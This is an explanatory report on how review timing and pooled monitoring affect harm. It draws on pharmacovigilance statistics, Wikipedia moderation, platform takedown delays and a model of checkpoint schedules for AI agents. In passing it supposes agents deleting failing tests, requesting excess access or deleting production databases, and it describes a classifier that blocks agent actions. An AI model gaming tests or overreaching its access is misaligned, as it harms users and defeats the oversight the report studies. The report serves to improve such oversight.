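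Memory should therefore matter most when the danger depends on what the user wanted. She can still recognize after a break that a command that plainly wipes a database is dangerous. But a request to delete some branches is dangerous only if she meant to keep them, and the prompt may not remind her. In the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, working memory likewise helped mainly with defects that required combining several parts of the code. Showing the user's original instructions next to the request, as two of the screens tested by Hossain and colleagues did, would remind her of some of what she has forgotten.

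Research on slow code review doesn't show whether waiting makes reviewers miss more defects. Meta measured how long code changes waited and how long reviewers looked at them, but neither measurement counts missed defects. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues found a link between missed bugs and reviewers' workload, which is different from how long changes waited. Even if the changes that waited longest contained the most missed defects, the delay might not be the cause, because reviewers may have put off the largest and most confusing changes.

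Waiting might sometimes help. The students in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues were more likely to refuse risky apps after a day or more without warnings. A developer who answers a request after a proper break may read it more carefully than one who answers her thirtieth in a row.

A direct test would show developers the same requests either immediately or 40 minutes later, with equal time to read them and the same number of other requests in between. Some requests should be plainly dangerous and others dangerous only because of something the developer had said earlier. If the delay lowered the catch rate only for the second kind, giving developers better reminders of what they had said would probably solve the problem. The experiments on agent approvals so far have not varied approval latency.

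The facts may also change during a long wait, and a reviewer can't catch this by reading the request carefully. Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 to delete a branch that nobody is using, and at 10:30 a colleague adds a morning's work to it. At 10:40 the prompt looks the same, and the developer approves a deletion that was harmless when the agent proposed it. Saving the state of the agent's run, as OpenAI's toolkit does, lets the agent continue hours later but doesn't stop other people from changing the branch. The software could check just before it acts whether the branch has changed since the request, and ask again if it has.

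## Which problems show up only when cases are reviewed together?

Some dangers don't show in any single case, however carefully a reviewer reads it. If a drug gives one extra patient in 10,000 a heart attack, that patient's doctor sees only a heart attack, which people also have without the drug. Someone has to count cases from many doctors to notice the excess. Comparing cases can also help a reviewer judge each one, but it means waiting for the other cases to arrive.

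### From one report to a warning

**Pharmacovigilance** is the monitoring of medicines for harm, mostly after they go on sale. Trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects, whether or not the regulator rushed to meet a deadline.

Suppose a patient in Europe develops liver failure three weeks after starting a new drug, and her doctor tells the manufacturer.

1. **Expedited reporting.** The manufacturer has 15 days to send a serious case like this one to EudraVigilance, the database of suspected side effects run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). For less serious cases it has 90 days.
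2. **Triage.** Software and staff check that the report is complete, look for duplicates and decide how urgent it is.
3. **Pooled analysis.** Every one, three or six months, depending on the drug, software summarizes the reports for each side effect. Assessors look for combinations of drug and side effect that stand out.
4. **Assessment.** A combination that deserves investigation is called a **signal**. If senior reviewers confirm it, EMA's safety committee decides whether to recommend a new warning or other action.
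5. **Periodic review.** The manufacturer also submits regular safety reports, and regulators use them to weigh the drug's benefits and harms again.

Very few reports lead to a new warning. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1.77 million reports in 2025, or about 4,800 a day. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals for the drugs they monitor. The safety committee assessed 60 signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new product information for doctors and patients.

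A single report can be enough to raise concern if it describes a condition that medicines usually cause. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends keeping a list of these conditions and showing every report of one to an assessor, regardless of the statistics.

### How a pattern stands out

For most conditions, assessors need to know whether a side effect turns up unusually often among a drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, described a simple measure of this kind of **disproportionality**. Here is an invented example:

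| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of the new drug's reports that mention liver failure by the share for all other drugs:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{3/60}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = \frac{5\%}{1\%} = 5$$

One common rule flags a combination if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval is above 1. The interval here runs from 1.7 to 15, so the software would flag it. When the first liver failure arrived, as one of the drug's first 20 reports, the ratio was already 5, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 34, which was too wide to tell whether liver failure was being reported unusually often.

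A ratio of 5 doesn't mean the drug multiplies the risk by five, because the database contains reports of suspected harm, not a count of everyone who took the drug. An assessor still has to read the three reports and consider other causes, such as alcohol or another medicine.

A company could look for similar patterns in its agents' work. Suppose one version of a coding agent deletes a failing test in 5% of sessions, while other versions do so in 1%. Each developer sees one deleted test, which may have been out of date anyway. Even a full history of one session wouldn't expose the problem, as a full task history would have in the invoice example, where harm built up over several steps. The company would have better data than a drug regulator, because it could count every session instead of relying on people to report problems. But the experiments on agent approvals tested decisions about single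 requests, so they don't show how much harm such monitoring would catch.

### How often to look

If the report that completes a pattern can arrive at any time, a monthly review picks it up half a month later on average, and a six-monthly review picks it up three months later. Reviewing more often reduces this delay, but every extra statistical test is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% chance each time, 12 monthly tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). Tests on accumulating data reuse earlier cases, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

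Statisticians deal with this by sharing a total allowance of 5% among all the tests, which makes each one stricter. Maro, Fireman and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential and SequentialDesign*, give an example with a drug that doubles the risk of some harm. Each plan in the table has a 90% chance of detecting the problem and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug is safe. "Cases" means cases of the harm among people taking the drug and people in a comparison group:

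| When the test is run | Average cases before a signal | Cases before stopping without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 78 | 78 |
| Twice | 57.5 | 84 |
| Four times | 50.4 | 92 |
| Continuously | 44.2 | 112 |

At ten cases a month, the average signal would come after 7.8 months with one test, 5 months with four, and 4.4 months with continuous testing. Four tests therefore give about 80% of the benefit of continuous testing. But a safe drug would stay under watch for 11.2 months with continuous testing, compared with 7.8 months with one test.

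In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance*, Silva and Kulldorff (2015) prove that for any plan that tests at intervals, there is a continuous plan that is uniformly better. For example, suppose a regulator plans to count cases in December and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more. If the 20th case arrives in August, the December result is already certain. Someone counting continuously could raise the alarm in August, with the same chance of a false alarm and of catching a real problem. They conclude that safety monitors should get data as often as possible and test the data on arrival.

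Getting the data can be the hard part. Maro and colleagues describe a pilot in Sentinel, a US system that monitors drugs through insurance claims. The pilot looked for a known link between a class of blood pressure drugs and angioedema, a dangerous swelling. The plan was to follow at most 112 cases, but the first batch of data contained 453 among matched patients, so the test could not give the early warning it was designed to give.

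*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) explains that the tests also assume old data stay the same, but insurers often correct claims later. A company monitoring agents would have the same problem if its staff kept changing their minds about which past actions were harmful.

Vaccine monitors do look often. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviews 18 rapid studies of vaccine safety, of which ten tested weekly and five monthly.

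Silva and Kulldorff's proof covers statistical tests, which software can run with very little compute. It doesn't show that a person should look at the evidence every day, and reading 30 unremarkable daily summaries might make a reviewer less attentive to the next one. A company can avoid this by running the test continuously and calling a reviewer only when the result crosses the threshold.

A review process can also use different schedules for different questions. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes a large trial in which researchers watched continuously for extra cases of a dangerous bowel blockage and tested at intervals whether they had enough evidence that the vaccine was safe. They did not have enough after 60,000 participants, so they enrolled another 10,000.

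### How much earlier the statistics find problems

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), by Alvarez and colleagues, tested whether pooled statistics would have found real side effects sooner. The researchers took 405 important side effects that regulators had added to the product information of 191 medicines. They then applied the three-report rule to the old data to see when it would have flagged each one:

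| Result | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised it by other means | 217 (53.6%) |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 (19.5%) |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 (26.9%) |

Where the statistics came first, they were ahead by an average of 2.45 years, so the half month added by a monthly review hardly matters. But a company that runs thousands of agent sessions a day might have enough data to reveal a pattern within hours, in which case a monthly review would cause nearly all of the delay.

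The lead of 2.45 years probably overestimates how much sooner patients would be warned. It starts when the software would have flagged the side effect, but someone would still have had to investigate and be convinced. There were 1,561 flags to investigate, or 7.2 for each side effect found early, and the study did not test whether busy assessors would have picked out the right ones. The study also counted only side effects that regulators eventually recognized. Alvarez and colleagues recommend using the statistics alongside other methods, because the statistics flagged almost half of the side effects late or not at all.

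Pooling doesn't help much when a harm is very rare. In the same presentation by Maro and colleagues, Leite describes a trial run of monthly monitoring with British medical records, covering 533,110 doses of flu vaccine given in one season to people aged 65 and over. If the vaccine had doubled the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, the monitoring would have had only a 25% to 33% chance of detecting the increase. The chance would have reached roughly 80% only if the risk had risen about fourfold.

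### Duplicates and sudden surges

Duplicate reports can easily distort pooled statistics. In the earlier example, a new drug had one liver failure among its first 20 reports. If two other people report the same patient and nobody notices, the drug appears to have three liver failures among 22 reports. The ratio rises to 13.6, with an interval starting at 4.8, and the software raises a flag even though only one patient had liver failure.

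A surge of unrelated reports can have the opposite effect. Suppose the drug has three liver failures among 60 reports, and then a news story about headaches prompts 240 headache reports. Liver failure now accounts for 3 of 300 reports, or 1%, the same as for other drugs, so the flag disappears even though the drug's risk to the liver hasn't changed.

Duplicate and irrelevant reports both take up assessors' time. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reports a senior regulator's warning that companies were creating duplicates by downloading reports, tidying them up and submitting them again. Citeline's *Pharma Frustrated With Revamped EudraVigilance Database* reports companies' complaint that they had to go through large numbers of reports, most of which had nothing to do with their products.

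Companies' own searches seem to have added little. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent European regulators 61 separate notices of possible signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies may have raised other problems in their periodic reports. The European Union has now dropped the requirement to send separate notices.

Software can reduce the work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes vigiMatch, which looks for probable duplicates by comparing patients, drugs and side effects. Another program, vigiRank, helps with poor reports by ranking possible signals on disproportionality, how complete and recent the reports are, and how many places they come from (*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*).

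Regulators can also change the threshold for a flag. EMA's guideline warns that a very low threshold produces more flags than assessors can handle and leaves them less time for the real problems, while a very high one delays or prevents detection. Flags become less reliable as a drug gets older. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) attributes this partly to the growing number and variety of reports, and to publicity. An agent that has been in use for a year might similarly need different thresholds from one released last week.

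### Who checks the assessors?

AI is taking over more of the triage. FDA researchers Wu, Xu and colleagues think software can increasingly check whether reports are complete, find duplicates and extract facts (*Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, 2026). They would leave it to people to judge whether a drug caused the harm, because nobody has described how experts do this in enough detail for a computer to follow.

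The same researchers had two AI models extract safety information from reports. For side effects of drugs, a small model trained for the task scored 0.54 out of 1, and the general-purpose model Llama-4, with no special training, scored 0.42. Llama-4 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its score is little evidence of what AI can do now. A more lasting concern is that an AI summary might leave out the detail that matters, and an assessor who reads only the summary couldn't tell.

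*Comparative safety signal prioritization of CDK4/6 inhibitors in breast cancer* (2026) used machine learning to rank possible safety signals for three cancer drugs for people to assess. There is little evidence on whether people make better decisions with such a ranking. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is a plan for a review that will map the research on using AI to judge causes, including how people oversee it.

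Even without AI, much more is known about how well the statistical systems perform than about how well the assessors do. EMA suggests judging a detection system by the share of real side effects it flags, how quickly it flags them, and the share of its flags that are real. A system can score well on all three while an assessor dismisses real signals. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, and EMA sent only about 3% as many to the safety committee. Many of the others were presumably known side effects or coincidences, but nobody can calculate the assessors' catch rate without knowing how many were real problems.

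These studies also don't compare assessors who see reports in monthly batches with assessors who see each report as it arrives. The case for pooling rests on patterns visible in the pooled numbers, and it is an open question whether people also read individual reports better in batches.

### Comparing cases side by side

An experiment on hiring suggests that seeing cases together can improve decisions about each one. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012), a working paper later published in *Management Science*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had 554 American students act as employers. Each employer saw one or two candidates who had already done a round of arithmetic or word puzzles. The employer could choose a candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and earned a dollar for each correct answer that person gave in the next round.

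Employers knew each candidate's sex and score, and that the average score was 10. Men and women did about equally well, so choosing by sex gained them nothing. This is how often they chose two of the candidates in the arithmetic task:

| Candidate | Chosen when seen alone | Chosen when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw a below-average candidate alone chose that person, compared with about 8% of those who saw two candidates together. Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, but this explains only part of the drop, since choosing at random would have lowered the share from 50% to 33%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that people reason more carefully when they compare, and that a second candidate gives them more information. In the word-puzzle task, scores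 influenced employers even when they saw candidates alone, so comparison may matter most where a stereotype is strong.

Comparing requests might also help people who review agents. Suppose five agents ask for access to the same database, four to read it and one to change it. The request to change it could look routine on its own but odd beside the others. The software could show the reviewer earlier requests for comparison, so she wouldn't have to wait for several to build up. No one has tested this on permission prompts.

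The hiring result may not carry over to agent approvals, because employers were choosing the best candidate, whereas an agent's request can be dangerous even if it is the best of five. If all five agents ask for more access than they need, a reviewer might refuse the worst request and feel comfortable approving the other four.

### When the first case is already too many

Patterns appear only after several people have been harmed. In an example from Maro and colleagues, a drug doubles a risk, and an average of 44 cases occur before continuous testing gives a signal. If the groups taking and not taking the drug are the same size, about 29 of those cases are among people taking it, and the drug caused about half of those. So roughly 15 people are harmed before there is good statistical evidence. With a single test at the end, 26 people would be harmed, 11 more than with continuous testing.

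If an agent deletes useful tests or sends needless emails, a company may be able to accept 15 cases before fixing the cause, but it can't accept 15 deleted production databases. EMA keeps a list of conditions that deserve attention after a single report. The company could keep a similar list and have someone investigate the first deletion at once. That might protect the next customer, but the first would already have lost their data unless someone could restore it.

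## Does checking before release prevent more than checking afterwards?

Checking before release prevents more harm when a bad item does most of its damage soon after people can see it. Reviewers may catch just as many bad items after release, but by then the damage may be done. Content moderation allows a comparison because some websites hold contributions until a reviewer approves them, while others publish everything immediately and remove what breaks the rules.

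### Holding edits until a reviewer approves them

Most editions of Wikipedia publish edits immediately. Some use software called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits from people the community doesn't yet trust and shows readers the last approved version in the meantime. On the German edition, account holders become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits and 30 accompanying comments, while people without an account never become trusted.

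Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions that had switched the software on at different times. They compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, allowing for the trend in each edition. They counted an edit as bad if someone later reverted (undid) it. Because the editions differ enormously in size, they measured changes in standard deviations of each edition's own monthly figures:

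| Who made the edits | Bad edits that readers could see | All bad edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| First-time account holders | −1.76 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Visible bad edits fell by far more than chance would explain in every group except returning account holders, most of whose edits the software doesn't hold. But the fall is partly built into the measure, because readers can't see held edits, so a bad edit that a reviewer reverts before approval never counts as visible. The fall still shows that reviewers usually reverted these edits instead of approving them. It doesn't give a catch rate, because a bad edit counts as good if a reviewer approved it and nobody ever reverted it. The measure also ignores how long a bad edit stayed visible, so ten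 seconds counts the same as a month.

Tran and colleagues had expected people to take more care if a reviewer was going to check their work, but the share of edits reverted didn't change significantly. Reviewers therefore can't count on their workload shrinking as contributors learn.

People without an account seem to have contributed less after the change. Tran and colleagues call this drop inconclusive after correcting for multiple tests, although their p-value (0.003) is below their own corrected threshold (0.00625). Before the change, about 67% of newcomers who had an account and whose first edits didn't get through came back within 60 days. The estimated rate was only about 2% lower afterwards.

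The waits behind these averages differ widely between editions. German Wikipedia has almost 20,000 reviewers, and the median review delay for edits by people without an account is two hours. Russian Wikipedia has about 2,400 reviewers, and the median is more than 13 days. A newcomer who waits that long might reasonably conclude that the edit was unwanted. Since April 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has refused to add the software to more editions because of technical problems and the staff time needed to set it up.

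### When the vandalism bot broke down

ClueBot NG is a program that automatically reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia. According to an analysis on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, it made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day between 2010 and early 2013. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments.

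While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. People and other programs at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted the remaining bad ones. Someone who measured only the final catch rate would have concluded that the bot made no difference.

According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the bot made the vast majority of its reverts within a minute of the edit, and no other tool could do this early work. The doubling is in the median for all reverts, so an edit that the bot would have removed in a minute could have stayed up many times longer. If 2,000 bad edits a day each stayed up for an extra hour, on pages with ten readers an hour, 20,000 more readers would see vandalism every day, even if volunteers eventually removed all of it.

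The bot also shows that checking afterwards can prevent almost as much harm as checking before release, if the check is fast enough. Few people read an edit that the bot removes within a minute, and harmless edits don't have to wait for approval. This works only for vandalism that software can recognize.

### How much harm is left to prevent

A simple formula relates review delay to exposure. Suppose the harm from an item has a half-life *h*, meaning that half of the remaining harm happens in each period of length *h*. If a reviewer removes the item after a delay *d*, then

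$$\text{share of harm still preventable} = 2^{-d/h}$$

| Review delay | Harm still preventable |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half of one half-life | 71% |
| 1 half-life | 50% |
| 2 half-lives | 25% |
| 5 half-lives | 3% |
| 10 half-lives | 0.1% |

A reviewer who catches 80% of bad items after two half-lives therefore prevents 20% of the harm (80% of the remaining 25%).

The formula also shows when waiting for better evidence is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of bad posts before publication, but 80% afterwards, because readers have complained about some of them. Checking afterwards prevents more harm only if 0.8 × 2^(−d/h) is greater than 0.6, which requires a delay of less than about 0.42 half-lives. The reviewer can therefore wait about ten hours if the half-life is a day, but if it is 24 minutes she can wait only about ten minutes, which is hardly enough time for the complaints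 to arrive.

This assumes that harm fades at a constant proportional rate, that removal immediately stops further harm, and that removal repairs none of the harm already done. It also assumes that every item has the same half-life, but a post that reveals someone's password to a thief may do all its damage in one view.

The formula can also give the wrong answer if the delay used is an average. Suppose a moderator removes half of the bad posts immediately and the other half after ten half-lives. The average delay is five half-lives, for which the formula gives 3%, but she has prevented about 50% of the harm. Calculating the share for each post and then averaging the shares gives the correct figure.

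### Attention fades more slowly than the formula predicts

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, asked how much harm platforms could prevent by removing posts within 24 hours. They cite estimates of how long posts on each platform take to attract half of their responses. Putting these into the formula suggests that a 24-hour limit would be useless on some platforms and more than adequate on others:

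| Platform | Half-life of a post | Preventable after 24 hours, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | practically none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 44% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 99% |

Schneider and Rizoiu then fitted a more realistic model to Twitter discussions from the second half of 2022. They used 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The median half-lives were 7.5 and 14 minutes, so the formula predicts that removal after a day would achieve nothing. The fitted model instead predicts a 29% reduction in harmful posts for #climatescam and 13% for the nationalist hashtags.

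In the model, attention drops quickly at first and then more slowly. For a typical #climatescam discussion, it implies that about 14% of direct responses to a post come after the first day.

A harmful #climatescam post also directly prompts 0.75 others on average, and each of those prompts 0.75 more, so the whole chain averages four posts, including the original. If moderators remove every harmful post after 24 hours, each one prompts about 0.65 others and the chain shrinks to 2.8 posts, which is the 29% reduction. Late removal therefore helps more when posts spread widely, because each removal also prevents later posts in the chain.

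These figures come from a model, and no platform removed the posts to test it. Schneider and Rizoiu also optimistically assume that moderators find every harmful post in the chain.

Evidence from Facebook also points to a long tail. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) analyzed more than 2 million posts in the American news ecosystem and found that 90% of engagement came within 30 hours. The formula with a half-life of 105 minutes would put 90% within six hours, though the two figures come from different sets of posts. In ordinary times before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Facebook's removals prevented 21% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have attracted. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1%.

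The half-life formula is therefore a reasonable guide for delays of one or two half-lives, but it can understate the value of a late review.

### Most of the delay comes before anyone reports the post

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms file records of the content they remove. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the 2024 records to estimate how long illegal content stayed online:

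| Platform | Records | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The estimates are, if anything, too short, because the method gives little weight to the longest delays. They are also a poor way to rank the platforms, because about 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright. For hate speech, YouTube's average was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. Platforms classify more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal, so these records may not be typical.

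Moderators' queues probably account for little of this time. Most platforms reported a median response time of less than 24 hours after notification, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content. Holding posts for approval can shorten that wait in a way that a legal deadline starting with the report can't, because reviewers get every held post without anyone having to find it.

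Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. Removal prevented at least 95% of views when it took less than nine hours on average, and about 60% when it took one day. Beyond 46 days, it no longer reduced the amount of illegal content in circulation. If a post's remaining views declined with a constant half-life, preventing 60% at one day would imply preventing only about 80% at nine hours. Early removal probably does better than that because it also stops people from resharing the post. The researchers assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, so the thresholds could be quite different for pirated films or terrorist propaganda.

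Faster removal can also mean more mistakes. Germany and Austria used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law because its short deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge, which threatened free expression. The Digital Services Act requires platforms only to act "in a timely manner". Truong and colleagues propose that platforms remove obvious cases immediately and make doubtful posts less visible until someone has assessed them properly.

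How much a long queue reduces moderators' accuracy is unknown. The European records don't include when a platform detected a post or received a report, so outsiders can't calculate how long each one waited for a decision. Platforms do not appear to publish moderators' accuracy by queue length or batch size, and no independent study seems to have measured it. Schneider and Rizoiu cite a 2020 estimate that each moderator handles 600 to 800 claims a day. In an eight-hour day, that is 36 to 48 seconds per claim. They take the estimate as a sign that platforms have enough staff to meet the European rules, but it doesn't measure how many of those decisions are right.

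### Posts that stayed up during extra review

For most users, Meta removed a post as soon as its software or a moderator judged that it broke the rules. Under Meta's cross-check program, posts by users on certain lists stayed up until someone had reviewed them again. The lists included politicians and journalists, as well as celebrities and companies that Meta calls business partners.

Meta's cross-check program was meant to reduce mistakes in enforcing the company's rules. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts each day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day, some of which would silence people such as journalists reporting from war zones. But the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, found in its December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five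 days on average. More posts may have entered the program than Meta could review, and a backlog built up.

If those posts drew engagement as quickly as the American news posts, more than 90% of it had already happened by the fifth day. A second review could still reach the right decision, but by then it could protect few people from a harmful post.

Posts in cross-check had also failed one check already, so they were much more likely to be bad than an ordinary post. Suppose the first check is right about nine in ten of them. Leaving ten such posts up then spares one harmless post and exposes people to nine harmful ones. This could still be sensible if the harmless post is important and the others are mildly rude, but not if the others incite violence. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred to leave up too much than to remove too much, because of "the perception of censorship".

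The Oversight Board couldn't establish whether the extra review made decisions more accurate, because Meta provided no evidence that it tracked this. The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove the most severe content during that review, and hire enough reviewers to keep up.

Meta replied in March 2023, in an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). It agreed to 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, declined five, and was still assessing one. It also promised to reduce the backlog and review times. In its detailed responses, Meta reported that it had already sped up decisions and committed to using reviewers who speak the post's language where possible, but warned that waiting for such a reviewer could sometimes delay a decision significantly. In April 2024, Meta renamed the part of the program that covers listed users "Secondary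 Sensitive Entity Review". The five-day average comes from the Board's 2022 opinion, so the wait may now be shorter.

### What harmless contributions lose by waiting

Holding everything for review would also have drawbacks. On the English Wikipedia, newcomers can write a new article as a draft and submit it to volunteers, who decide whether to publish it. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014) argue in *Accept, decline, postpone* that this process, called Articles for Creation, made newcomers less productive. As its use grew, newcomers who created pages produced fewer articles that lasted at least 30 days.

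Slow review was the first suspected problem, but reviewers dealt with 65.5% of drafts within 24 hours and left only 11% for more than a week. The more likely problem was that other editors couldn't easily find the drafts. Google didn't index them and published articles didn't link to them, so fewer people helped improve them than worked on articles that went straight into the encyclopedia. Newcomers never submitted 29.4% of their drafts for review.

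Surviving articles dropped in February 2011, but use of the drafting process rose sharply only from the middle of that year, so the process can't explain the whole decline. People who choose to write a draft may also need more help than those who publish directly. Still, a lack of collaborators could explain why holding contributions did more damage here than in the 17 editions that Tran and colleagues studied. A newcomer's first article usually needs other people's work, unlike a date correction in an existing article.

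Reviewers in this process also had a reason to be too strict. If they accepted a weak article, experienced editors could criticize them for it, so declining was safer. Patent examiners faced the opposite pressure because they had to justify a refusal. A website that starts holding contributions for review may therefore see its false alarm rate rise along with its catch rate, and people whose good work it rejects may leave without complaining.

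Publishing first gives reviewers information they can't get from a held item, because readers can report errors and experts can correct them. But people have to see the item before they can report it, so somebody is harmed before the reviewer finds out. That may be acceptable for a clumsy paragraph about a village church, which a reader can fix in a minute, but not for a false accusation against a living person.

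Delay reduces the value of a harmless edit more when the edit is urgent. A spelling correction is worth about as much after two hours, and perhaps even after 13 days, but an edit that gives the new route of an approaching hurricane is worthless by then. FlaggedRevs holds both edits for review if they come from someone without an account, because it sorts edits by who made them, not by how urgent they are.

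## How often should an agent stop to be checked?

An agent should stop more often if its steps often go wrong, if checks are quick, and if one mistake spoils a lot of later work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) use these factors to calculate the fastest schedule of checks. Their calculation assumes that people never miss a mistake, but real reviewers do miss some, and they may miss more if the agent stops too often.

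### Checking every step or only the result

Zhou and colleagues saw an agent select July 9 when asked to book a trip starting on July 4, though the agent's own list of actions recorded a click on July 4. A user who looks only at the end may find the flights, hotel and restaurants booked for the wrong days. Checking every click would catch the mistake early, but it would take her about as much work as booking the trip herself.

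Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, people mostly went through the same sequence:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix it.
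4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

A checkpoint partway through the task adds a confirmation, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo if something is wrong.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so these stops depend on signs of trouble rather than a schedule.

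### Finding the fastest schedule

In the model by Zhou and colleagues, each step *m* has a probability *p*<sub>m</sub> of going right if all the earlier steps were right. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong until someone fixes the mistake.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The probability that she finds everything in order is

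$$P(i,j) = p_{i+1} \times p_{i+2} \times \dots \times p_j$$

The probability that the first mistake is at step *m* is

$$Q(i,m) = p_{i+1} \times \dots \times p_{m-1} \times (1 - p_m)$$

For example, if the first two steps each go right 70% of the time, a check after step 2 has a 49% chance of finding both right. There is a 30% chance that the first mistake is at step 1 and a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it is at step 2.

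Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time to finish from step *i* with the best possible schedule. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time with the next check after step *j* is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P(i,j)\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q(i,m)\,\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big]$$

The user always spends time confirming. If everything is right, she continues from step *j*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, she inspects the steps up to *m* and corrects the mistake. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*, and she continues from step *m* − 1, the last step she knows is right. *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks.

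*T* depends on the expected time from later steps, so the search works backwards from the end of the task, where the expected remaining time is zero. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task whose steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing a step. Correction time can be ignored because every mistake needs correcting whatever the schedule.

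After step 4, the only possible check is after step 5:

$$V(4) = 1 + 0.15 \times [1 + 1 + V(4)]$$

*V*(4) is on both sides because the agent may get step 5 wrong again. Solving gives *V*(4) = 1.3/0.85 = 1.53. After step 3 there are two options, and a check after step 4 takes longer on average (2.96) than waiting until step 5 (2.39). Continuing back to the start gives this table, with the best choice in each row in bold:

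| Last confirmed step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and, if she finds no mistake, again after step 5. This takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 if she checks every step and 9.7 if she only ever checks at the end. The 9.7 is higher than the 8.89 in the table because the table's figure is for a user who switches to the best schedule after a mistake. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes equally long under any schedule. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and the later steps depend on them.

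The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, but only a final check when they succeed 99% of the time.

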